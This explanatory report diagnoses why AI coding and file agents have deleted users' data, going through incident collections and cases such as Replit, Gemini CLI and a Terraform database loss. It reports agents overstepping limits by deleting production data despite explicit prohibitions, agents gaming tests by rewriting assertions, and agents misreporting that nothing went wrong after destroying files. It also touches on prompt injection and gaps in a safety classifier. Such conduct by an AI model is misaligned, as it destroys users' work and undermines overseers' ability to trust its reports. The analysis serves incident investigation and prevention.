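# Diagnosing why an AI agent destroyed data: misinterpretation, malfunction and other causes

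## What has to be explained when an agent deletes data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results before choosing again. Programmers use agents to write and test code; other people use them to sort mail, tidy folders or run cloud servers. These tasks require permission to change things, and agents with that permission have sometimes destroyed data that their users wanted to keep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of agents that wiped an entire drive, erased a home directory or destroyed documents in iCloud. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database behind SaaStr's live service during a code freeze. The user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang,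 Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the incident offline.

An investigator cannot tell from the damage alone why an agent deleted data. An empty table looks the same whether the agent read the request too broadly, mistook the live database for a test copy, ran a command that misfired, ignored a rule or obeyed text that a stranger had planted. To tell these causes apart, the investigator has to know how an agent gets from a request to a deletion.

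### The agent cycle

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next step. In Codex this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, at the end, the request itself. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a shell command. The harness may check the call against its rules or ask the user to approve it. It then runs the command and adds the output to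 the context, which the model uses to generate the next step. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The model sees only text about the disk, and a deletion that prints nothing looks much like any other command that finished without an error. The model's closing message to the user is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the state of the files. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred.

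The context also has a maximum length. When a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can leave out an instruction from the first hour. The transcript is the full ordered record of messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.

### Where each cause enters

A broad reading interprets the request as covering more than the user meant. It happens at the start of the cycle, when the model works out what the user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant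 only the copies on their own machine.

An agent can understand a request and still be wrong about the system it is working on. A false state belief is a wrong belief about files, servers or earlier results that the agent acts on. The agent may have invented or guessed something that the tool outputs didn't show, or relied on text that was out of date. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that trusted an eight-day-old notes file instead of inspecting the running site's code. The agent concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed.

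Tool errors occur later, between the tool call and its effect, when the command, shell or harness does something other than what the agent meant. Zhong and colleagues report an attempt to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats an unescaped tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory, so it deleted the home directory. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a related problem. A junction is a folder entry that redirects to another place on the disk, so a deletion that follows it can remove files there.

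An agent disregards a prohibition when it takes an action despite an explicit rule against it in its context. The fault lies in the choice of action. In the study by Al Hasan and Biswas, one developer told an agent working on a live service to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent edited a configuration file, and the service failed to start.

An agent can disregard a rule only if the rule is still in its context. Wang and colleagues list an assistant called OpenClaw whose user had told it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. Compaction removed that instruction, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. This case is closer to a broad reading of the request, though the harness caused that reading by removing the limit.

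An injected instruction is text that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads, and that the agent treats as an order. It arrives in tool outputs, from a web page, an email or a project file. This can happen because the harness puts those outputs in the same context as the user's request. Codex gives messages roles that indicate how much weight each deserves, but this only works if the model follows that ranking.

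A single loss can involve several of these causes. The Replit incident involved a standing rule against changes, which points to a disregarded prohibition. The version that Wang and colleagues rebuilt also contains a hazard, which is a feature of the environment that makes an ordinary step harmful. In this case, the project's tests used the same database as the live site. An agent that ran the tests to check its repair would wipe live records without intending to delete anything, because it held a false state belief.

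### Misinterpretation and malfunction

People who discuss such incidents often ask whether the agent misunderstood the request or something broke. In a misinterpretation, the agent has a true picture of the system and working tools, and it does what it took the request to mean. The agent that deleted remote branches is an example, because it had set out to delete them. In a malfunction, a false belief about the system's state or a tool error causes the agent to do something other than what it thinks it is doing. For instance, the agent that erased a home directory had set out to remove one oddly named file.

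Misinterpretation and malfunction do not cover every case. An agent that edits a file despite a rule against editing may have understood the request, seen the files correctly and issued a command that worked. An agent that obeys a planted instruction carries it out accurately, even though the user's own request was clear. "Misinterpretation" could be stretched to include misjudging how much the rule mattered or who was speaking, but it would then group together cases that need very different fixes. Clearer wording might have saved the remote branches, but it would not have helped a user whose wording was already clear.

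In its article, Anthropic names another possible cause, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which would also be neither misinterpretation nor malfunction. Anthropic wrote, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in service, that it had not seen this in practice.

Words like "believe" and "mean" need some care when applied to a program. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and treats all four as observable flaws in output or behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. In this sense, an agent has a false state belief when its text and next steps would make sense only if the file or server were in a state it was not in. Similarly, Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" in their study to label unsupported claims that work was done, without judging intent.

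### Why the cause matters

Each cause calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Where it enters the cycle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | The model interprets the request | A narrower request, or a question to the user before any deletion the request does not name |
| False state belief | The model relies on missing, guessed or outdated information | A fresh look at the live files or server before a destructive step |
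| Tool error | The shell or harness carries out the call | Correct quoting and path handling, and checks on what a command changes instead of how it is worded |
| Disregarded prohibition | The model picks an action with the rule in its context | Permissions that make the action impossible, in place of a written rule |
| Injected instruction | A tool output brings in outside text | Screening outside text, or tracking where data came from |

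A remedy for one cause usually fails against another. A rule never to touch the production database doesn't help if the agent mistakes that database for a test copy. Wang and colleagues point out that defences against injection are designed to detect planted instructions, so they have nothing to detect when nobody has planted any. Zhong and colleagues observe that if compaction has removed a rule, a better model alone cannot fix the problem, because the rule is no longer there to follow.

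Anthropic argues that whatever the reason behind a dangerous action, the defence is to block it. This is a serious objection to sorting deletions by cause, and a good argument for someone who only wants to prevent the next loss. Zhong and colleagues applied a similar principle in a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them.

A barrier against deletion is harder to build when it has to let wanted deletions through. Anthropic uses a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. On a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action, which is the same mistake an agent makes when it reads a request too broadly. Anthropic also deliberately hides tool outputs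 from the classifier to protect it against injection, so when an agent names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Holding changes back for review avoids some of these judgements, but it only protects files on the user's machine and cannot recall an email or restore a remote database.

### What happened, why, and who is responsible

Reports of deleted data tend to mix three questions: what the agent did, why it did it, and who is responsible for the loss. Diagnosis is the attempt to answer the second, and it easily goes wrong when investigators answer one of the others instead.

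Some reports that an agent deleted data are wrong, so an explanation of why it did so is of little use until someone has confirmed that it did. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season. Wang and colleagues checked the story against the investigation by the Swedish broadcaster, which blamed human error. Of the 253 records they collected, this was one of two that were contradicted. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model.

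An agent's apology does not establish why it deleted the data either. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes an agent that blamed the loss on its "own carelessness", which could equally describe a misread request, a wrong path or an unescaped character.

Responsibility is a separate question, which depends on who could have foreseen the loss and who had agreed to bear the risk. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. One could settle how to divide the blame between the user and the editor's maker without learning why the agent deleted more than the duplicates.

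### Three collections of incidents

Much of the evidence about causes comes from three collections of public reports, which differ in what they include and how they label it.

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are issues, or public complaints, filed on GitHub, a site that hosts code projects. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government register of software flaws. The reports cover overwritten files and leaked passwords as well as deletions. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated impact. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destruction. They worked through 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output by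 hand and refined the definitions. A report can have several causes.

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures, including false reports of finished work as well as lost data. The annotators gave each issue every label that applied, both for what went wrong and for what contributed to it, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. After training, two annotators agreed almost completely with the first author on small validation sets of 30 and 39 issues.

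The ROGUE-AI catalogue of Wang and colleagues covers incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They verified 244 of 253 records and found 199 eligible, meaning that an action the agent chose caused the harm and that the incident could be rebuilt without retraining a model. In 72 of the 199, the harm occurred in real use; most of the others are researchers' demonstration attacks or vendors' tests. Two language models from different vendors assigned the labels, and a third settled their disagreements. Each incident gets a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the request was unclear. This rule makes incidents easier to count but hides cases where several causes contributed. When a model relabelled the 72 real-use incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause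 in 55. The catalogue also supplies incidents for experiments that compare a rebuilt incident with a matched control, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause.

All three collections share a reporting bias because they contain only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers overrepresent visible and severe failures, and that companies which resolve incidents internally rarely appear. Wang and colleagues say much the same of their catalogue. None of the three collections counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so none can show how often agents delete data.

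The bias probably also affects which causes get recorded. Users can tell at once when an agent breaks a rule they wrote. An agent's false belief about a server shows up only in the transcript, which public reports rarely include, so it is more likely to go unrecorded or be labeled as a different cause. The collections are also not independent samples. Zhong et al. and Al Hasan and Biswas both draw heavily on GitHub complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so some of the agreement between their findings may come from reading the same complaints.

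## The agent read the request too broadly

Users often give an agent a one-sentence request without specifying which objects it covers or what the agent may do to them. "Clean up", "fix", "archive" and "reset" describe a result but not the steps. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches hasn't said how old the branches must be, which machine to clean up, or whether to delete them. The agent has to decide all three before it can issue a command.

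| Request | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the old branches" | Delete finished branches on the user's own machine | Delete them on the shared server as well |
| "Fix the failing test" | Correct the code that the test checks | Rewrite or remove the test |
| "Archive last year's files" | Move the files to storage and keep them | Pack them into a compressed file and delete the originals |
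| "Reset the database" | Restore its default settings | Remove every table and start from an empty database |

Some users intend the broad reading. A developer who resets a test database usually wants the tables gone, and many teams routinely delete finished branches from the server. An agent that always read requests narrowly would leave the job half done whenever the user meant more. The best argument for this diagnosis is that an agent with an accurate understanding of the system, working tools and no intention of breaking a rule can still destroy data by choosing a sensible reading that the user didn't have in mind.

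Developers' working habits add to the risk. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rarely give an agent a complete specification at the start. Developers refine the request turn by turn as they see what the agent produces. That works for code edits, because a developer can usually undo a bad one. But if the agent's first attempt deletes data, the developer's correction comes too late to prevent the loss.

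### Wrong goal and wrong scope

An agent can perform a different operation from the one the user asked for, which Zhong and colleagues call a wrong goal, or perform the right operation on too much, which they call a wrong scope. They found a wrong goal in 76 of their 290 reports and a wrong scope in 50, though not all of these involved a deletion.

Some agents pursued the wrong goal. One deleted files that the user wanted archived, and another deleted files that the user wanted renamed. Others changed a test's assertions, the lines that state the correct result, so that the test passed while the fault in the program remained. Other agents got the scope wrong. When a user asked for a file in the project, one agent searched the entire home directory. Another user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

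These labels describe how the act differed from the request, but they don't explain why. The renaming case, for example, could have been a malfunction. A program can rename a file by copying it under the new name and then deleting the original. If the copy fails and the agent doesn't notice, the file is deleted instead of renamed, even though the agent understood the request. Archiving can go wrong in the same way.

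The agent that deleted all the project's code is a poor example of a broad reading for a different reason. No reading of "only the files you created" covers files someone else wrote. But an agent has no record of earlier sessions except what the harness puts in its context, so it may have to infer from dates or notes which files are its own. In a project written largely by agents, it could conclude that nearly all of them were. If so, it read the request correctly but held a false state belief. Zhong and colleagues' short descriptions do not rule this out, so their figures measure how often agents' actions did not match the request, and an unknown share of those cases came from misread wording.

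The agent is still more likely to have misread the scope of the request than the action. People often leave scope to context, but hardly anyone says "rename" and means "delete". "Archive" is more ambiguous, since some archiving programs can delete the original files after packing them.

### Signs for and against a broad reading

An investigator has good grounds for this diagnosis when four things hold:

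- The agent named the right objects before it acted. It knew that these were the remote branches or the live database, which excludes a false state belief.
- The command did what the agent intended, which excludes a tool error.
- No rule in the context forbade the deletion. If one did, the case belongs with the disregarded prohibitions.
- What the agent deleted fits some reading of the verb that the user chose.

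Judging by the published account, the branch deletion that Anthropic described meets all four. The agent chose its target deliberately, and people do remove old branches from a server when they clean up.

This diagnosis is less likely if the agent's stated plan was narrower than what it did. If the agent wrote that it would remove local branches and then removed remote ones, it had read the request narrowly, and something went wrong between the plan and its effect. The diagnosis also fails if no competent colleague would have taken the request to cover what the agent deleted. That test is not always reliable, because it depends on the team's customs, and the same request may cover branches on the server in one team but not in another. People who judge this after a loss also know the outcome, which makes the broad reading seem less reasonable than it did beforehand.

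A harder case is that of the Cursor user who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicates. "Duplicates" could mean files with the same name, the same contents or roughly the same purpose, and the user may not have said which copy to keep. In a code project, unrelated folders often contain files with identical names, and the program needs all of them. An agent that treated files with the same name as duplicates could delete many that the program needs while following a recognisable reading of the word.

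Even so, the agent deleted 90% of the project, and a competent colleague would have stopped long before that. A script that deleted both files in each pair, or one that ran in the wrong folder, would explain the figure at least as well as a broad reading of the request. Switching off the protection isn't conclusive evidence either, because it allowed the agent to delete files without specifying which ones, though an agent might take it as a sign that the user expected many deletions.

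### Whether the agent should have asked

In every case of this kind, one can object that an ambiguous verb doesn't excuse the agent, because deleting something without asking is poor judgement however the request is worded. The user can answer a question in a few seconds, whereas a deletion may be permanent.

Let *p* be the chance that the user meant the narrower reading, *L* the time lost if the agent deletes too much, and *c* the time the user needs to answer a question. Asking is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user meant only the local branches, rebuilding the remote ones would take 40 hours, and answering a question takes one minute. The expected loss from going ahead is 48 minutes, so the agent should ask even though it is 98% sure that the user meant the remote branches too.

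But an agent asks only if it notices a question to ask. If it took "clean up" to include the server and never considered another reading, it in effect set *p* to zero, and no loss would be large enough to make asking worthwhile. In that case the misreading explains why it didn't ask. An agent that wrongly assumed there was a backup got *L* wrong, which is a false state belief. The objection is right about an agent that noticed both readings, knew the loss would be permanent and went ahead anyway, because that agent did show poor judgement. The visible reasoning in the transcript sometimes shows which case applies, for example when the agent mentions the second reading before acting.

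Asking for confirmation every time causes its own problems. Tang and colleagues found developers telling agents to stop asking, and agents that kept asking anyway. Zhong and colleagues observe that users who face frequent approval prompts often approve everything blindly. Asking is therefore most useful when the agent does it only before deletions that the request doesn't clearly name, which requires the agent to recognize when a request is unclear.

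Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested something close to this ability. They took partly finished tasks from three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. They then told five models that they could either act or ask a question. Each model responded ten times to each of 400 situations, with 150 from ALFWorld, 150 from ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop.

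The models often acted without being given a goal. GPT-5.6-Sol, the OpenAI model in the test, took an action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, acted in more than 91% of its responses in every environment. In some responses, the model wrote that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

Models were much more likely to act when the situation suggested a next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the next step was obvious, such as when the agent had just picked up a book and walked to a shelf. It acted in 28.9% of responses when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

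This result weakens the case that the verb in the request caused the deletion. If an agent has just printed a list of old branches, deleting them may be the obvious next step whatever the user asked for. The agent would then have been responding to the list, and clearer wording might not have stopped it. Investigators can check this by changing the verb and seeing whether the agent still deletes the branches.

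Liu and colleagues ran a version of that check while fine-tuning models on recorded examples of completed tasks. They replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong and counted how often the model took that action anyway. The rate generally rose as training went on, while the models' attention to the words of the task fell. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to predict the next recorded action by continuing a familiar sequence, regardless of whether that action fits the task.

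In one example, a fine-tuned model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Judged by its stated plan, the agent had not misread the request. Changing the training penalty so that the model's predictions depended more on the task raised its average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%, without any user rewording a request.

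These environments are very different from a developer's terminal. They contain nothing valuable, no user is waiting, and their requests are meaningless, while real requests are vague. The experiment shows that models can act without a usable request, but it doesn't measure how often coding agents delete files without asking.

### How often developers complain of a misreading

Tang and colleagues gathered 20,574 sessions of real work from 1,639 repositories, each of which stores the code and history of a project. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers saved in public GitHub projects between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from developers who opted in to having their command-line sessions logged in early 2026.

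The study separates a developer's instructions (what they explicitly asked for) from their intentions (what they wanted). It counts a failure of either kind only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted candidate episodes with supporting quotations. It then rechecked the candidates and discarded those that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. The researchers added this second pass because the first had flagged behaviour that no developer had complained about and had attributed failures to agents on the basis of files that were missing from the logs.

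An episode can have more than one label. The most common, violation of an explicit constraint, applied to 38.33% of episodes. Misread intent came second at 26.95%, and 10.20% involved an agent going beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. The gap between the top two was wider in command-line sessions, at 49.49% and 24.31%. Developers therefore complained more often about violated constraints than about misread intent, though part of the difference may only reflect how easy a broken rule is to notice. Many of the constraints were minor, such as an order to reuse an existing to-do list.

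The developer had left an important gap in the instructions in 44.10% of the misread requests, or about 12% of all episodes. One developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The other misreadings were labeled with some other cause, so more careful requests would probably have prevented fewer than half of all misreadings.

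The episodes are fairly reliable. Two experts reviewed 200 and judged 93% to be genuine, and on a sample of 30 sessions reviewers rated the extraction's completeness at 1.77 out of 2 on average. The cause labels are much less reliable. On a test sample of 100 episodes, the model's labels exactly matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time, and the two experts had matched each other only 65% of the time. Some mismatches were only partial, because an episode could have several causes. Still, experts reading the same record often disagreed about why the episode had happened, so the 44.10% figure is rough.

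In 90.50% of these episodes, the harm was wasted effort and lost trust, not irreversible damage. The study also leaves out developers who restored a file without mentioning it to anyone. It is good evidence that agents often misread requests, but it doesn't reliably show how often a misreading leads to a deletion.

### The Baude case

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost files in what might look like an extreme example of a broad reading. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), he had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message admitting that Claude had deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and his constitutional law notes from 2023. The next day, which Al Watan gives as 5 November, he wrote on X that Claude had "deleted a year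 of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus". PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the post. Baude later recovered everything through Dropbox.

His request to "update the page numbers" was ambiguous. It might refer to the numbering of the notes or to the pages they cite, and it might cover one document or a whole folder, but none of these readings includes deleting a syllabus. The agent also seems to have understood the job. According to Al Watan, it reported a single wrong reference, involving pages 484 and 485, and acknowledged that it had not made the requested changes. In PC Format's Polish translation of the message, the agent calls the deletion accidental. This evidence suggests a malfunction rather than a broad reading of the request.

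It is unclear which malfunction occurred. The translated message mentions a .doc file and "top-level" notes, which normally means files directly in a folder rather than in its subfolders. The agent may have made temporary copies to read old Word documents, then deleted too much when cleaning up. This is a guess, and it relies on the agent's own explanation, written after the loss.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which Claude model was involved or how it had access to the files. Cross leaves open whether the cause was a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools or permissions that were wider than intended. Baude's account establishes what he lost and what he says he asked for, but not why the files were deleted. The command that deleted them would help narrow down the cause. If it named the syllabus,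 Claude had picked that file out for deletion. If it named only a folder or a pattern, Claude may not have known the syllabus was there.

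## The agent had a false picture of the files or servers

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an empty folder, and the agent deletes a folder that it believes is empty but that holds a year of photographs. The agent understood the request and chose a suitable command. A false belief about the system is a convincing diagnosis when changing one fact about that system would make the same action correct, as it would here if the folder had been empty. Clearer wording wouldn't have helped, because an agent told to "delete it only if it's empty" would still have believed the folder was empty and deleted it.

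The test is easy to abuse because an investigator can make almost any deletion look sensible by imagining a suitable belief. The investigator should therefore find evidence of the belief besides the deletion itself, such as a sentence in the agent's plan or a later step that depends on it. For example, an agent that looks for files just after its own command destroyed them evidently expected them to still exist.

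Often the agent should have checked its belief before acting, since listing a folder takes a second. But it can't recheck every fact before every step, and which check would have caught the mistake depends on where the belief came from.

### Four ways to be wrong about a system

People tend to call any false statement by a language model a hallucination, so the word can cover four quite different situations when an agent is wrong about files or servers.

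The agent may have invented the belief, with nothing in its context to support it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that kept making up the path of a user's home directory and trying to work on files there. Such inventions often do little damage, because a command to delete a path that doesn't exist usually fails, but they become dangerous when the invented name happens to belong to something real.

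The belief may also come from an outdated source. For example, the eight-day-old notes file led another agent to plan to replace a working login system. The notes could have been correct when someone wrote them, but the system had changed since. In a busy session, even output that is minutes old can be out of date, often because of the agent's own commands.

A third possibility is that the agent acted on a guess that it had some reason to believe but never checked. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a user of GitHub's Copilot described an agent that had mangled a file while editing it. The agent said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but after the deletion it turned out not to have enough of the original left in its context, according to a copy of the discussion on frontpage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data made a similar guess when it assumed that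 its command would affect only staging, a test copy of the service.

Finally, the agent's picture can be accurate but lack the one fact that makes the next step harmful. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the tests and the live site share a database, which is noted in the project's README file. An agent that hasn't opened that file can run the tests without knowing this. Calling this a false belief is a stretch, since the only false part is an unstated assumption that the tests are safe to run. It still belongs with the other cases because a fact about the system, rather than the wording of the request, explains the loss.

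Incomplete pictures may be the most common of the four. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 real-use incidents, 62 of which involved no attacker. They conclude that the agents in those 62 did what the task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a production path or an amount of cryptocurrency in an unexpected unit. The most frequent root cause in real use was "wrong target" (23 incidents), which covers actions on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. That label includes both agents that invented a path and agents that read an old one, so the count doesn't show how common each is.

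### Searching backwards for the source

Investigators can often use the transcript to tell them apart. They start with the harmful command, or the sentence announcing it, and write down what would have to be true for the command to make sense. Then they read backwards to find the most recent output relevant to that fact.

| What the search finds | Diagnosis | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
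| A specific claim, and no output that supports it | Invention | Looking the name or path up before using it |
| An output that was right until something changed | Outdated source | A fresh look just before the destructive step |
| An output that fits the belief but also fits its opposite | Unchecked guess | A check whose result would differ between the two |
| An output that contradicts the belief | Oversight | A model or a second reviewer that takes the output into account |
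| Accurate outputs, none of which mentions the hazard | Incomplete picture | A visible warning, or removal of the hazard |

An investigator who stops reading too soon can easily mistake an oversight for an invention. In the same Hacker News discussion, a developer recalled giving Claude a to-do list with some items already ticked off. Claude started on one of the finished items, deleted every file in the folder of database code and began writing new ones. It wrongly thought the work still had to be done, but it had the information to know otherwise, since the item was ticked on the list and the folder was full of files.

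The search has to cover the text the model received, which can differ from what the user saw. Commenters in that discussion described harnesses that truncated a command's output or didn't report failed commands to the agent. If the harness dropped the crucial line, the agent didn't overlook it. Compaction causes the same problem, because an output can remain in the transcript after the harness has removed it from the context.

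Finding a source for the false belief doesn't prove that the model used it. The model could have produced the same belief from habits it picked up in training, and the match could be a coincidence. The search still shows what information the agent had to support the belief, which is usually enough to decide what needs to change.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta is a product lead at Cyware, a cybersecurity company. He describes himself as a curious product manager, not a developer, according to Slashdot. In July 2025 he was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

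The agent found that it couldn't rename its own working folder, so it issued one command to create a new folder next to the old one and another to move all the files into it. Gupta then couldn't find the new folder. The agent searched several times before admitting that the files were gone. It wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful.

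Those searches are good evidence that the agent had a false belief, because it would have had no reason to look for files it knew it had destroyed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* attributes the loss to "misinterpreting" a failed command. "Misinterpreting" here means that the agent misread the result of its own command, and nobody suggests that it misread what Gupta wanted.

The move command depended on the new folder existing. The most obvious evidence for that would be the result of the command that was supposed to create the folder. If that result contained an error, the agent overlooked it. If the command printed nothing, the agent had only weak evidence, since creating a folder in the standard Windows shell prints nothing when it works. One Hacker News commenter noted that programs normally rely on a numerical exit status, where zero means success. A harness that didn't pass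 on a failure status would be partly at fault. The agent's word "silently" suggests an unchecked guess, but the agent wrote it after the loss and hedged it with "likely".

The agent next believed that the files had arrived. Readers who went through Gupta's record noticed that after the first move only subfolders remained in the original folder, and that the agent then moved those separately. Both a successful move and a destructive one would leave the original folder without files, so the agent could have found out which had happened only by listing the destination's contents. According to one of those readers, the agent repeatedly insisted that it could see only inside the project folder, and the destination was outside it. The harness may therefore have let the agent send files to a place it couldn't inspect.

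It's less certain what happened to the files. Gupta thought each one had overwritten the last, but he wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands and had used AI to help with the analysis. Several readers disputed his explanation, one because no overwritten file turned up where it should have been if he was right. How much damage the missing folder caused depended on the shell's rules, but the agent's mistake about the folder came first. Gupta's original post is no longer on GitHub, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*, though the AI Incident Database lists an address for what it calls a purported record of the full session.

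### DataTalks.Club and the swapped state file

DataTalks.Club offers online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real servers, databases and networks it manages. When someone asks for a change, Terraform compares the configuration with this list and plans to create any database that is in the configuration but not on the list. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list, so whether it is harmless or disastrous depends on which state file is in the folder.

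On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to his existing setup, according to his account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but sharing would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was working on a new computer and had left Terraform's state file, which lists the existing resources, on the old one. Without it, Terraform began creating the whole infrastructure again. In a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, so it was already creating them when he stopped it. When he asked why there were so many, the agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of anything existing.

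Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using Amazon's command-line tool. He also fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder without his noticing, replacing that evening's state file with the one for the live course platform.

Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed running `terraform destroy` instead. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the resources, it could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let the agent run it. The command deleted the live database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic snapshots he had been counting on as backups. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see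 and restored it about a day later.

The agent's proposal made sense only if the state file listed just the duplicates. It did earlier that evening, because Terraform records resources as it creates them. The agent then unpacked the archive, which made its information about the file outdated. Because the agent's own command caused the change, this was also an oversight.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the loss of the live database. The same command, run with that evening's state file, should have removed the duplicates and left the live platform alone. Blaming an "old" state file is also slightly misleading, because the file from the old computer accurately described the live platform. The agent had an outdated belief about which file it was using.

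The agent may instead have known that the state file now described production and disregarded a prohibition. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev says he had explicitly told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. The agent's stated reason doesn't quite rule this out, because Terraform had created the live platform too. But the agent made the proposal while deleting duplicates, and neither account mentions any sign that it had connected the archive with the command. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was watching and didn't realise that the files had changed, though the agent had more reason to know because it had unpacked the archive itself.

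Before destroying anything, Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline includes an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. A list that included the live database would have contradicted the belief, but only if somebody read it before the deletion began.

### iCloud placeholders in Claude Cowork

Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes an incident in which Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday work on a user's own files, deleted iCloud placeholders. These are entries for files whose contents are stored in Apple's cloud service and not on the computer.

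iCloud can free up disk space by removing a file's local data, as The Eclectic Light Company (2023) explains. A program has to download the data again before it can read the file. Older versions of macOS left a hidden stub file in its place. Since the Sonoma version, released in 2023, there has been no separate stub. The original entry stays where it was but becomes "dataless", according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2023), although the file may look the same as before in the Finder, the Mac's file browser.

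A program can get different information about a file than the user does. *Getting Ready for Dataless Files* quotes a developer, Thomas Clement, who asked the system for information about such a file in May 2023 and got a "no such file" error. He got the same error in the Terminal. In *handling files offloaded to iCloud?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, another developer describes a Mac that automatically moved documents to iCloud when its disk filled up. His program then received notices that the files had been removed. If a user reports a folder of documents and an agent reports a folder of empty or broken entries, both could be describing their evidence accurately.

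An agent tidying such a folder might well mistake the entries for leftovers, which would be sensible to delete. But deleting a file from iCloud Drive also deletes it from the cloud, so the agent would be removing the only full copy.

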